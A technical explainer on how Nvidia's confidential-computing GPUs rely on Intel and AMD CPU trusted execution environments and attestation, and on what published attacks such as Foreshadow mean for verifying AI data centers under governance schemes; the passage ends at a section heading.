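# How confidential computing on Nvidia GPUs depends on host CPUs, and what attacks on those CPUs mean for AI governance

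## Trusted execution environments and attestation

Confidential computing is a family of processor features that let one party run software on another party's machine while hiding the software's data from the machine's operator. It is mainly used in the cloud. Intel and AMD build these features into their server CPUs, and Nvidia's data-center GPUs have a version that works only alongside a protected virtual machine on the host CPU. The same hardware can also produce signed evidence of what software a machine is running. This interests people who work on AI governance, because such evidence might let a regulator or a foreign government check what AI chips are doing. The evidence's reliability depends on the CPU protections, which security researchers have broken repeatedly since 2018.

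### What a TEE protects, and from whom

On an ordinary computer, the operating system can read any program's memory, and the hypervisor, the host software that creates and runs virtual machines, can read the memory of any operating system running in them. Encrypting the disk and the network does little to prevent this, because the processor has to decrypt data before it can compute on them. A cloud customer therefore has to trust the provider's staff and software, and anyone who compromises either could read the customer's data.

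A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that runs code and holds data out of reach of the machine's other software, including its operating system. According to *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, the hypervisor still controls which virtual machine runs and how much memory each one gets, but it can no longer see or modify the contents of that memory.

A TEE can protect either a single program or a whole virtual machine. The first kind is called an enclave, and the main example is Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX). An enclave protects the program even from the operating system it runs on. This keeps the amount of trusted code small, but developers have to write software specially for it, and early enclaves had little memory. The second kind, a confidential VM, protects a virtual machine including its operating system. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions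 (TDX), which came with its fourth-generation Xeon Scalable processors. AMD's is SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging), on sale since 2021. An existing application can move into a confidential VM without recompilation and with only a modest slowdown. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* reports a slowdown of about 4% on a standard integer benchmark and 2% on server-side Java for AMD's first SEV-SNP chips. The drawback is that the customer has to trust an entire guest operating system, and any bug in it is inside the protected VM. AI work mostly has to accept this, because a GPU needs a driver and the driver needs an operating system kernel.

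The processor protects a confidential VM's memory in two ways. Inside the chip, data are unencrypted and the hardware enforces access rules. AMD's processors keep a table that records the owner of each 4-kilobyte page of memory, and they block writes from anyone else. Intel's memory controller tags each 64-byte line that belongs to a confidential VM and returns zeros to outside software that tries to read it. The processor can't enforce access rules on the separate memory modules, so it encrypts each line before it leaves the chip, using a different key for each confidential VM.

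The vendors are fairly explicit about whom their designs protect against. In the white paper that introduced SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) trusts the chip, its built-in security processor and the protected virtual machine. It assumes that the hypervisor, the host's firmware, the device drivers, the other virtual machines and all plug-in devices are malicious and may be working together. Intel's TDX makes similar assumptions about host software, according to *Intel TDX Demystified*, a detailed review by Cheng, Ozga and colleagues (2023). Neither design guarantees that the protected code will run, since the operator can always switch the machine off.

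Some of the attacks that eventually succeeded did not contradict the vendors' promises, because they fell outside the stated threat models. AMD claims to protect against an attacker who removes memory chips and analyzes them offline, but it excludes attacks on the memory bus of a running machine because it considers them complex and says they require considerable local access and resources. It also leaves it to programmers to write code that does not leak secrets through its timing and memory-access patterns. Cheng and colleagues list power glitches and the analysis of timing and power consumption as outside TDX's threat model.

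### Attestation, step by step

A confidential VM looks the same as an ordinary one to a remote user, so an operator could advertise TDX, leave it off, and read everything. Attestation addresses this by giving a remote party, called the verifier, proof of what hardware and software is running. The proof is an attestation report signed with a key held in hardware. Intel calls the report a quote when it is meant for remote parties. The steps below follow Cheng and colleagues' account of TDX. AMD's procedure differs mainly in which component signs the report.

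It begins with measurement, which means taking a cryptographic hash of whatever the machine loads. While the hypervisor assembles a new confidential VM, the TDX module, a piece of Intel-signed software that manages such VMs, hashes each initial page in blocks of 256 bytes, together with the address where it goes. The result accumulates in a register that locks when the launch is complete. These first pages normally contain the virtual machine's firmware. For software that loads afterward there are four more registers, which nobody can overwrite. The VM can only extend them:

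new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ hash of the next component)

Here ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end. Because the hash function cannot be reversed, a program that loads later cannot remove the trace of one that loaded earlier. Firmware measures the kernel before starting it, the kernel can measure the applications, and so on. Every later measurement depends on the first link being trustworthy, which is why the locked register comes first.

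Next, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has not used before. The VM passes the nonce to the TDX module, which places it in a 64-byte field of the report. A compromised machine therefore cannot reuse a report from before it was compromised, because the old report would lack the new nonce. The VM can also generate a key pair and place a hash of the public key in the same field. The verifier can then set up an encrypted channel that must end inside the measured VM, which prevents a compromised machine from forwarding the request to a clean one and presenting the answer as its own.

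At this point the report carries only a checksum made with a secret that never leaves the CPU, so no other machine can check it. An Intel enclave on the same machine, called the quoting enclave, verifies the checksum and replaces it with a digital signature made with a private key, the attestation key. The signed report is called a quote, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. Whoever holds the attestation key can forge quotes.

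The verifier needs a reason to trust the key that signed the quote, so the quote comes with a certificate chain. Each certificate authenticates the key below it, starting from a root certificate that the manufacturer publishes. The verifier checks this chain, confirms that none of the keys has been revoked, and checks that the quote contains its nonce. It also compares the machine's firmware versions with the vendor's current list, and the measurements with reference values for the software it expects. If every check passes, the verifier usually releases a secret, such as the key to an encrypted disk. Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, describes the effect as delaying the security decision and delegating it to the guest's owner. A customer may hire a third party to do the checking, but Google's review of TDX states that the decision to trust remains the customer's.

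A successful attestation check leaves several things unproven. The measurement identifies the software only to someone who already has the reference hash. Judging whether that software behaves well also requires source code and a way to show that the binary came from it. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers gaps in measurement perhaps the most likely failure. If the hash omits a configuration flag or environment variable that changes what the program does, the operator can change the behavior without changing the measurement. An attacker can also compromise a kernel after launch, even if it was sound at the start. Finally, standard reports contain no information about who has physical custody of the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* treats physical custody as a separate layer of trust that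 CPU vendors do not supply.

### The Intel and AMD signing chains

Every chain starts from a root of trust, the hardware component and manufacturer key on which all other trust in the chip depends. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Intel engineers first released by the company in 2021, describes Intel's root of trust. Each processor has a secret in its fuses, the provisioning root key, and Intel keeps a copy. The processor can use this key to derive a Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which is specific to that processor and its patch level. Intel derives the same PCK from its copy of the root key and issues a certificate for it.

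On the machine, one Intel-signed enclave, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, holds the PCK. When a quoting enclave first starts, it generates an attestation key and sends the public half to the Provisioning Certification Enclave, which confirms that the request comes from a genuine quoting enclave on the same machine and signs the key with the PCK. The chain runs from Intel's root certificate to the PCK, then to the attestation key, and then to the quote. In servers with several processors, the processors generate shared root keys at random, sometimes after the server has left the factory. Intel's registration service receives copies of these keys before it issues certificates.

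TDX relies on an SGX enclave to sign its quotes for remote verifiers, so Intel's setup documentation requires SGX to be enabled before TDX attestation will work. Chuang, Seto and colleagues point out in *TEE.fail* that attestation for both technologies leads back to the same Provisioning Certification Enclave. A customer who uses only TDX therefore still depends on SGX for every quote. Anyone who extracts the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) from a single machine in good standing can certify an attestation key of their own making and sign quotes for software that runs outside any TEE. They can do this even if nobody has found a flaw in TDX's isolation of virtual machines.

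AMD instead signs reports on a small separate microcontroller in its chips, the AMD Secure Processor, which has its own fuses, memory and cryptographic hardware. This processor measures a confidential VM's first pages, assembles the report and signs it with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). It derives the VCEK from a secret unique to the chip and the version numbers of its bootloader, its operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the CPU's microcode (the updatable layer beneath the instruction set). A change in any of these gives a new key, and AMD built the derivation from one-way hash functions so that old firmware cannot compute a newer version's key. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes a certificate chain in which the AMD Root Key certifies the AMD SEV Key, which certifies the VCEK. Each processor generation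 has its own Root Key and SEV Key, with minor exceptions. AMD's server generates VCEK certificates on request, even for firmware versions that do not exist yet, so that customers can fetch them before an update.

Intel's signing keys are used inside enclaves on the main CPU, which keep their working data in the same memory modules as everything else, so an attacker who learns to read enclave memory has a path to the keys. On AMD chips, forging a report generally requires subverting the secure processor or obtaining its secret. Both designs still depend on the manufacturer. Gloria Z notes that anyone who obtains a chip's key, or can certify one, can produce valid reports for any measurement without having the chip.

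### Patches and TCB recovery

A TEE's trusted computing base (TCB) is the hardware, firmware and software that its security depends on. Flaws in the TCB turn up often enough that Intel has a standing procedure for them, called TCB recovery. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, Intel issues corrected components, operators install them, and verifiers can then use attestation to tell which machines have them. The verifier sees a status for each machine. "UpToDate" means that the machine has the latest patches and no known advisory applies. "SWHardeningNeeded" means that it has the latest patches but some vulnerability remains until the author of the enclave or VM changes its code. A machine can also be "OutOfDate". The verifier decides what to do about each status.

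Intel numbers these events and has run at least 20 of them. In the twentieth, Intel warned that its verification library might omit some advisories about the TDX module, although the status itself would be correct. Operators get time to install the fixes. Under Intel's guidance on grace periods, a provider that runs its own cache of Intel's reference data can keep serving the older data while it patches, until those data expire. A verifier with reason to distrust the operator would do better to fetch the data directly from Intel. AMD handles patch levels through the VCEK, since the version numbers are part of the key. Powell advises verifiers to check that every vulnerability they care about is fixed in the oldest firmware the chip will still accept.

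Recovery has two limits. Intel describes the CPU's logic as immutable, so a flaw there is permanent unless microcode or software can work around it. The status also describes only a patch level, so someone who copies a key from a fully patched machine can produce quotes with the status "UpToDate", and nothing in those quotes shows that the key was copied.

### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

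How the processor protects data in memory largely determines which attacks can reach such a key. This protection can provide three distinct properties. Confidentiality means that someone who reads the memory learns nothing about the data. Integrity means that the processor detects if someone has altered the data. Freshness means that a read returns the latest value written.

Freshness is the easiest property to overlook, because an attacker can violate it with genuine data. Suppose a program stores the number of password attempts a user has left. In a replay attack, the attacker copies the encrypted memory that holds this number while it is three, guesses wrong twice, and puts the copy back. The copy decrypts correctly, so the program reads three instead of one, and the attacker never needs the key.

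The first version of SGX, on client machines, guarded against all three kinds of interference. It did so with a unit in the memory controller called the Memory Encryption Engine, which *Memory encryption for general-purpose processors* presents as the first cryptographic memory protection of its kind in a widely deployed general-purpose processor. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) sets out the scheme. Each 64-byte block has its own 64-bit version number, which changes with every write, and the encryption is

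ciphertext = data ⊕ AES(address ‖ version number)

where ⊕ is the bitwise exclusive-or and AES is the standard block cipher under a secret key. A message authentication code (MAC), a short checksum that only a holder of the key can compute, reveals tampering. Since the version numbers also sit in ordinary memory, an attacker could try to roll back block, version number and MAC together. The engine prevents this by arranging the version numbers in a tree, with each level protecting the one beneath it and the topmost counters on the chip itself, where nobody can roll them back. A useful side effect is that the same data, written twice, encrypt differently each time.

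The tree also made the scheme hard to enlarge. Johnson and colleagues describe two ways to protect more memory. Designers can put more counters on the chip, but protected memory then grows only in proportion to the space the counters use. They can also add levels to the tree. Each level multiplies the protected memory by eight, but it requires additional memory reads and takes up memory itself. Meanwhile, cloud customers had begun to put whole applications into enclaves, on servers with several processors. Intel decided to drop the tree. According to Chuang and colleagues, the change raised the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

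Server SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP instead use AES-XTS, a mode of encryption that cryptographers designed for disks. In outline:

ciphertext = AES(data ⊕ T) ⊕ T

The value T depends only on the key and the address. There are no version numbers to store or fetch, so the delay is small and the protected region can be as large as the memory. But the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Someone watching the memory bus cannot decrypt a line but can tell when it returns to an earlier value. If they know some of the data, they can also build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to contents.

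Intel added other defenses against software attackers to compensate for the loss of the tree. Such attackers could use an alias, a second address for the same physical memory, to get around the access rules. Server processors use a spare bit in each memory line's error-correction data to record whether protected code wrote the line. If an enclave reads a line that unprotected code wrote, the hardware shuts SGX down. Johnson and colleagues concede that no hardware can detect aliases within the protected region at run time, so firmware checks for them once, at boot. TDX can also add a 28-bit MAC to each line, which catches direct tampering with memory but does not restore freshness. The MAC covers the ciphertext, the address-dependent values and the ownership tag but no version number, so an old line passes the check if an attacker puts it back at the same address with its old MAC.

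The designs are meant to provide the following guarantees, according to Johnson and colleagues for SGX, Cheng and colleagues for TDX and AMD for SEV-SNP.

| Design | Against software on the machine | Against someone with access to the memory modules |
|---|---|---|
| Early client SGX | Confidentiality, integrity, freshness | Confidentiality, integrity, freshness |
| Server SGX | Confidentiality, integrity, freshness | Limited confidentiality |
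| TDX | Confidentiality, integrity, freshness | Limited confidentiality; integrity if the MAC is on |
| SEV-SNP | Confidentiality, integrity, freshness | Limited confidentiality |

Intel itself more or less acknowledges that the encryption's protection is limited. Johnson and colleagues write that it holds only against someone who sees the ciphertext once, "and not while the system is changing the data". This was probably a reasonable tradeoff for a cloud company with guarded data centers. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change the encryption engine, so Intel cannot reverse the tradeoff on machines already in use.

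### Attestation as a tool of governance

This trade-off changes when the operator is the party being inspected. In the scheme Gloria Z outlines, an AI company or a government declares what its data centers are running. An auditor then requests attestation reports from the machines, with evidence from the GPUs attached, and compares the measurements with a list of approved software. The auditor could be a regulator, a treaty partner or a co-owner of the computers, and would not need to see users' conversations or the model's weights. The scheme is appealing partly because companies are already building such systems to sell privacy. But a cloud provider that attaches probes to its customers' servers risks its business, whereas a state that means to evade a treaty has a strong reason to try, controls the building and the machines, and can take as long as it likes. It may also have influence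 over a chip vendor. Gloria Z therefore treats physical attacks, side channels and vendor collusion as in scope for treaty verification, including the memory bus attacks that AMD set aside in 2020.

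## How Nvidia's confidential GPUs depend on the host CPU

An auditor who wants to know what an AI data center is running needs evidence about its GPUs, since they do most of the computation. Nvidia's data-center GPUs have offered a confidential mode since the H100, part of the Hopper generation. Using it requires a host CPU with Intel TDX or AMD SEV, according to Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), which recommends SEV-SNP. The hypervisor assigns the whole GPU to a confidential VM, where the Nvidia driver controls it.

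Nvidia has published only outlines of the design. Much of what outsiders know comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), a study from IBM Research and Ohio State University. The researchers added logging to the open-source parts of Nvidia's driver, intercepted library calls from the closed parts, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents. Their test machine had H100 GPUs and AMD CPUs with SEV-SNP.

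### From power-on to a running workload

The host turns on the GPU's confidential mode. In Nvidia's walkthrough of the H100, the host changes a persistent setting and resets the GPU. The firmware then wipes the GPU's memory and sets up a hardware firewall before opening the PCIe connection to the CPU. An operator can also leave the mode off, so a customer needs attestation to check that it is on.

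Several small processors inside the GPU start one after another, and each new one runs only firmware signed by Nvidia. The Foundation Security Processor starts first and then starts the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the rest of the GPU. The GSP then starts a security processor called SEC2. The GSP's firmware is bundled with the driver, so software in the confidential VM supplies it, through memory that the host can read and change. The Foundation Security Processor checks the signature on the first part of this firmware, and that part checks the rest. Someone who controls the VM or the host can therefore withhold the firmware but cannot substitute their own.

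The driver and the GSP also set up a session using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices and exchanging keys. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange to agree on a master secret over a connection that others can read, then derive a separate key from it for each kind of traffic. Gu and colleagues count 44 keys on an H100: six for the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the eight copy engines that move data in bulk. Each copy engine has four keys because the operating system kernel and ordinary programs use separate keys, and each needs one key per direction.

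The firewall blocks the host from most of the GPU's control registers and from the compute protected region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory. To test how well it blocks the registers, Gu and colleagues read the entire 16-megabyte window through which a host reaches them, four bytes at a time. With confidential computing off, 7.94% of about 4.2 million reads returned nonzero values and 80.25% returned errors. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 locations (0.02%) still returned nonzero values. Nvidia has not documented most of these registers, so the researchers could not determine whether the ones still readable are harmless. The scan also tested only reads, and a register can be dangerous if the host can write to it.

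The last step is moving data into the GPU. An ordinary GPU fetches data directly from the host's memory, but the CPU blocks devices from a confidential VM's private memory. The driver and the GPU instead use a staging buffer, which Nvidia calls a bounce buffer, in memory that the whole host can read. To send model weights, software in the VM encrypts them with a session key and writes the ciphertext to the buffer. A copy engine fetches the ciphertext, checks it, and decrypts it into the protected region. Results return by the reverse process.

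The encryption is AES-GCM with 256-bit keys, which produces an authentication tag along with the ciphertext:

(ciphertext, tag) = AES-GCM(session key, counter, data)

The sender and the receiver each keep their own counter and advance it after every message. The same data therefore encrypts differently each time, and a replayed message fails because the receiver's counter has already advanced. This gives PCIe traffic confidentiality, integrity and freshness, even against someone with a probe on the bus. The encryption of the host's own memory modules does not provide freshness.

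### What leaks around the encrypted data

Gu and colleagues identified six paths that data take between the VM and the GPU, and examined what a malicious host could learn or change on each. This host can only read and write the shared memory and the exposed registers, and has not broken into the VM.

| Path | Protection | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Driver commands to the GSP | Encrypted contents | Queue positions and message headers are readable, and the host can change the positions |
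| Memory transfers through the GSP | Encrypted contents | Timing can reveal the size of a transfer |
| Memory fault reports | Encrypted contents | A visible pointer moves with each new fault |
| Unified memory, which moves pages between CPU and GPU | Encrypted work, signed setup commands | The setup channel's queue and completion signals have no protection |
| Erasing freed GPU memory | Signed commands | Commands are readable, and completion signals have no protection |
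| CUDA, Nvidia's platform for GPU programs | Unknown | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The first path is probably the most exposed. The researchers matched the driver's messages against the encodings of 1,588 command types and found that a message's unencrypted header can sometimes reveal its command type. The host cannot write a valid command itself, but it can alter the queue positions to make the GSP repeat, skip or reorder commands. On the second path, the researchers timed 4,394 transfers over the life of one VM and found that transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes.

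None of these leaks exposes model weights or prompts. But weights and prompts travel on the CUDA path, which Gu and colleagues could not trace. They saw the CUDA driver collect encryption keys and inferred that it uses them for this traffic. They reported all their findings to Nvidia and recommended that it encrypt the queue metadata too.

### The GPU's own attestation

The GPU can sign a report about itself without using the CPU's keys. During manufacturing, Nvidia burns a unique private key, the device identity key, into each GPU's fuses. According to Gu and colleagues, only SEC2 can use it. At boot, the GPU derives an attestation key pair from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, then signs the public key with the device identity key. Different firmware produces a different attestation key, much as in AMD's scheme for CPUs.

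*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov et al., 2026) describes how a verifier uses these keys. The verifier sends the GPU a nonce, and the GPU returns a report that contains the nonce and is signed with the attestation key. The verifier also checks a chain of five certificates, which runs from the attestation key through the device identity key and two intermediate Nvidia certificates to Nvidia's root. The GPU supplies the first two certificates and the driver supplies the others. Since someone might have tampered with the driver, the verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy. It then queries an Nvidia server to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

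The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the versions of the driver and the GPU's boot firmware. The verifier uses these versions to download Nvidia's reference values, then compares every record with the values that Nvidia allows. The GPU fails if any record doesn't match. According to Nvidia's release notes (2025), a GPU also fails if it is in developer mode, which allows access to performance counters that could leak information.

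A remote verifier with a fresh, valid GPU report can conclude that a genuine Nvidia GPU is running approved firmware in confidential mode. The report does not identify the VM that the GPU serves, and it does not cover the program or AI model that the GPU is running. Evidence about the program and model has to come from the CPU's measurements of the confidential VM.

### What the confidential VM holds

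The GPU's signature is independent of the CPU, but most of what makes the signature useful is in the VM.

| Item | Where it is | What someone who controls the VM can do |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity key and attestation key | GPU | Request genuine reports, but not forge them |
| GPU firmware | GPU, after a signature check | Withhold it, but not alter it |
| Session secrets | GPU and VM | Decrypt and forge the traffic between them |
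| Nvidia driver | VM | Send the GPU commands |
| Weights, prompts and outputs outside the GPU | VM | Read and change them |
| Verifier, if it runs locally | VM | Skip the check or fake its result |
| Setting that marks the GPU ready | VM | Turn it on without a valid report |

Anyone inside the VM can easily get the session secrets. Gu and colleagues loaded a modified copy of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, and read the keys that the CUDA driver passed to it. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, confirmed on newer hardware that the VM does its half of the encryption in ordinary software. They recorded 17,505 calls to OpenSSL's decryption function while a GPU sent 8.25 gibibytes to the VM.

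Software in the VM also decides whether to trust the GPU. According to Nvidia's release notes, the driver accepts no work until someone sets a "GPU-Ready" bit, either with Nvidia's attestation software or by hand. Nvidia's white paper puts the key exchange one step before attestation, so the GPU shares session keys with the driver before anyone has checked the evidence it produces. Asad and Grunseid therefore seem to be wrong when they write that the GPU releases these keys only after attestation succeeds.

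Nvidia recommends a remote verification service over a verifier inside the VM. An attacker in the VM cannot tamper with the remote service. A customer can also withhold the key to an encrypted model until a remote verifier has approved reports from both the CPU and the GPU. But the customer depends on the CPU's report to know what software will receive the key. An attacker who can forge that report could present the forgery with a genuine GPU report and obtain the model.

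### What an attacker gains

An operator who finds a way to read a confidential VM's private memory, but not change it, can directly read the weights, prompts and outputs that pass through the VM. They can also copy the session keys, each of which both encrypts messages and creates their authentication tags. Since the operator already controls the staging buffer, they should be able to intercept a message, change it and give it a valid tag if they keep track of the counters. A flaw that only lets an operator read the CPU's memory could therefore let them alter what the GPU computes.

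Full control of the VM makes this simpler. In normal operation, the driver can have the GSP copy data out of the GPU's protected region, so an attacker who controls the driver could do the same. They could also run a different program from the one the customer approved. Gu and colleagues add that most published attacks on Nvidia GPUs assume the attacker can already run code on the same GPU, and that someone who has taken over the VM can do so.

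An attacker can sometimes get into a confidential VM without exploiting a CPU flaw. Many cloud providers deploy software with Kubernetes, and Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command session in a confidential VM as its most privileged user. To counter this, they attest each application separately, give secrets only to the application, and disable memory dumps in the VM's kernel. These measures address an administrator who uses ordinary tools, but they still rely on the CPU to protect the VM's memory.

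Even after a complete takeover, the attacker cannot extract the GPU's identity key through the driver, load unsigned firmware, or make a report show approved firmware when the GPU is running something else. GPUs attached to other VMs have different session keys. Traffic recorded in an earlier session should also stay secret, because the GPU and the VM destroy their keys when a session ends.

These protections are probably not enough for a regulator. They can establish that an approved GPU exists and is in the right mode, but a regulator usually wants to know what the GPU is being used for.

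Nvidia has also set a security goal that its product cannot meet without a stronger guarantee from the CPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against basic physical attacks as a goal, and say that interposers on PCIe and on DDR memory, the type in the host's modules, should not be able to leak data or code. Nvidia's own encryption covers PCIe. For DDR memory, the company relies on the CPU vendor, and AMD explicitly excluded attacks on the memory bus of a running machine.

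### Hopper and Blackwell

Large AI models need several GPUs, which exchange data over Nvidia's NVLink connections. At first, each Hopper GPU needed its own confidential VM. Nvidia later added a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns eight Hopper GPUs and the four switches between them to one VM. According to Nvidia's announcement, the mode leaves out NVLink encryption to improve performance. Traffic between the GPUs and the CPU is encrypted, but someone with physical access to the NVLink connections might be able to read the traffic between GPUs.

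Blackwell, the next generation, has encryption hardware in NVLink itself. The August 2025 white paper describes a mode in which one VM controls up to eight Blackwell GPUs with encrypted links, but according to Nvidia's release notes from that month, the software still supported only one GPU per VM. A user later reported in a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, that eight-GPU systems worked with 590-series drivers. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid of the company Confidential.ai had tested eight B200 GPUs in one TDX virtual machine. Encryption reduced NVLink bandwidth by about 10% to 18%, but a well-configured system generated text only 1% to 3% more slowly overall.

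The generations differ less in how they protect the GPU's own memory. The H100 does not encrypt its memory, because the memory chips share a package with the processor and Nvidia considers them safe from everyday physical attack tools. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition has memory chips outside the package and, according to Nvidia's release notes, encrypts traffic to them. The notes list no such feature for the B200.

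All of these changes protect data after it leaves the CPU. On both Hopper and Blackwell, the confidential VM still runs the driver and has access to the plaintext.

### Direct device assignment

The staging buffer leaks information and also slows transfers. Asad and Grunseid measured a rate of about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU, which is limited because the driver's encryption runs on only one CPU core at a time. The effect on performance depends on the workload. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found that an H100's confidential mode reduced throughput by 4% to 8%. Schambach and colleagues measured losses of 35% to 63% for a small language model on an H200, with the largest loss when the model handled one request at a time.

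CPU and GPU makers intend to replace the buffer with direct device assignment, in which the GPU reads and writes the VM's private memory itself. The main standard is the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), which Intel implements as TDX Connect and AMD as SEV-TIO. In the sequence Gu and colleagues describe, the host first contacts a security manager inside the GPU. A trusted component on the CPU's side, the TEE Security Manager, then checks the GPU's identity and measurements and passes the evidence to the VM, which makes the final decision. If the VM accepts the GPU, hardware at both ends encrypts the PCIe link. The CPU's input-output memory management unit, which controls what memory each device can reach, then lets the GPU access the VM's private memory.

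This would remove some weaknesses. The driver would no longer have to encrypt each kind of data separately, so there would be fewer chances to leave something unencrypted. The hardware and the TEE Security Manager would hold the link's keys, so someone who read the VM's memory should no longer find them. But the driver, the plaintext and the decision to accept the GPU would remain in the VM. The VM would also depend on more of the CPU, since the TEE Security Manager and the memory management unit would now control which devices can reach its memory. The VM and the GPU would have to trust each other, because a compromised GPU could read the VM's private data.

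Direct assignment has been slow to arrive. According to the white paper, Blackwell will support it in the future, with a compatible CPU. Linux gained initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, released in February 2026. Four months later, the B200s that Asad and Grunseid tested with a 595-series driver still used staging buffers.

### Nvidia's own CPU

Nvidia also makes CPUs, so it could in principle stop relying on Intel and AMD. Its first server CPU, Grace, lacked the necessary features. According to Tom's Hardware, Grace's successor, Vera, includes Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) and supports direct device assignment. CCA has a similar purpose to TDX and SEV-SNP. Linaro, which develops software for Arm processors, says it gives a cloud customer an environment that even the hypervisor cannot enter.

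Nvidia combines its Vera CPUs with its Rubin GPUs in the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, announced in January 2026. VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every bus across 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the NVLink connections between the GPUs. That is a large step up from eight GPUs in one VM, but the GPUs still depend on the CPU. CRN Asia reported in *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* that Nvidia credits Vera's confidential computing feature with making a TEE of this size possible.

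The dependence therefore moves from Intel or AMD to Nvidia. A verifier would trust one company instead of two, which is simpler, but a single compromised manufacturer could then undermine both the CPU's evidence and the GPU's. Vera also has up to 1.5 terabytes of memory in separate modules, so Nvidia faces the same tradeoff between capacity and freshness that led Intel to give up its integrity tree. A promise to encrypt every bus is not enough to establish that Vera resists attacks on the memory bus better than Intel's and AMD's chips, because that depends on how Nvidia resolved this tradeoff.

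## Foreshadow and later software attacks that read secrets

Software on the host can sometimes read a TEE's data without breaking the memory encryption. The protected program and the operator's software share parts of the same processor, such as its caches, and data can leak through those parts. Attacks that exploit these leaks need no physical access. Most expose a tenant's data, but a few have exposed Intel's attestation keys, which is much worse for a verifier.

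### Speculative execution

Fetching data from memory can take a processor hundreds of cycles. To avoid waiting, it predicts what the program will do next and works ahead, which is called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, or the program wasn't allowed to read the data, the processor discards the results. But discarded work can leave a trace in the cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used data. An attacker can have the discarded instructions read a secret byte and use it to choose which of 256 locations in the attacker's own memory to load. The byte is discarded, but the chosen location stays in the cache and loads faster than the other 255, so the attacker can learn the byte by timing all 256. Researchers published the first attacks of this type, Spectre and Meltdown, in January 2018.

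### How Foreshadow read enclaves

SGX at first seemed immune to Meltdown. Meltdown begins with an illegal read of the operating system kernel's memory, which triggers a page fault, as Schneier explains in *Speculation Attack Against Intel's SGX*. An illegal read of an enclave triggers no fault and returns a dummy value, so the instructions that follow cannot use the secret.

Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018) found a way around this in *Foreshadow*. They had started as two separate teams. One, at KU Leuven, reported the flaw to Intel on January 3, 2018, and the other, from Technion, Michigan, Adelaide and the Australian research group Data61, reported it 20 days later.

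Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical ones with tables that the operating system controls. SGX checks the access after this translation. An attacker who controls the operating system can mark an enclave's page as absent, so that the translation fails before the SGX check. The processor should then stop the access, but Intel's chips sent the unfinished address to the first-level (L1) cache, the one closest to the core. If the enclave's data were there, speculative instructions could use them in unencrypted form, because data inside the chip are not encrypted.

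Earlier speculative attacks on SGX depended on particular patterns in the enclave's code, which a careful developer could remove. Foreshadow worked even when the enclave's code had no flaws, and the enclave did not have to be running. It could read the entire memory of enclaves, including those Intel supplies. Intel confirmed that the flaw affected all its Skylake and Kaby Lake Core processors with SGX. Intel also found two variants that affect more than SGX. They might let a malicious virtual machine read data in the L1 cache that belongs to the hypervisor or to other virtual machines.

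### The stolen attestation key

Van Bulck and colleagues extracted the attestation key from Intel's quoting enclave and used it to sign quotes for code that they controlled and ran outside SGX. A remote party accepted the quotes as proof of a genuine enclave. The cryptography worked as designed, and the verifier could not detect the deception from the quote.

Stealing one machine's key also undermined trust in other SGX machines. To protect users' privacy, Intel had chosen a group signature scheme, in which a valid signature proves only that some genuine SGX machine made it. A verifier could not tell which machine had signed a quote, so it could not pick out the quotes signed with a stolen key. An attacker with one such key could therefore sign valid quotes for any number of enclaves that did not exist. This is presumably why Van Bulck and colleagues wrote that the keys they extracted "affect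 millions of devices".

Intel's current certificates tie each quote to one processor, so the company can revoke a single machine. But someone first has to notice that the machine's key was stolen, and an operator who steals the key from their own machine will not report it. Van Bulck and colleagues considered detection unlikely because Foreshadow leaves no trace in typical log files and an attacker with full privileges can edit the logs anyway.

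### Data leaks and key leaks

If an operator reads a tenant's data, the attestation report is still true, because the machine did load the software that the report describes. But an operator who has the attestation key can forge a report. Customers who trust the forgery may then send their secrets to the operator, so a key leaked from one machine can expose the data of people who never used that machine.

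The difference between leaking data and leaking an attestation key matters even more to a regulator than to a cloud customer. An AI company that runs its own models on its own machines already has the weights and the prompts, so an attack that only leaks data would do little to help it deceive an inspector. With a stolen attestation key, it could claim to be running approved software while running something else.

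A confidential VM generates a key pair for its encrypted channel to the verifier. An operator who reads the private key from the VM's memory could take over the channel and answer in the VM's place. The report would still be right about what the VM loaded, but the verifier might no longer be connected to that VM. This is a weaker form of deception than forging reports, because the operator has to launch the approved software first, and the stolen key works only for that VM and only while the verifier keeps accepting it.

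### Patches, new keys and vulnerable machines

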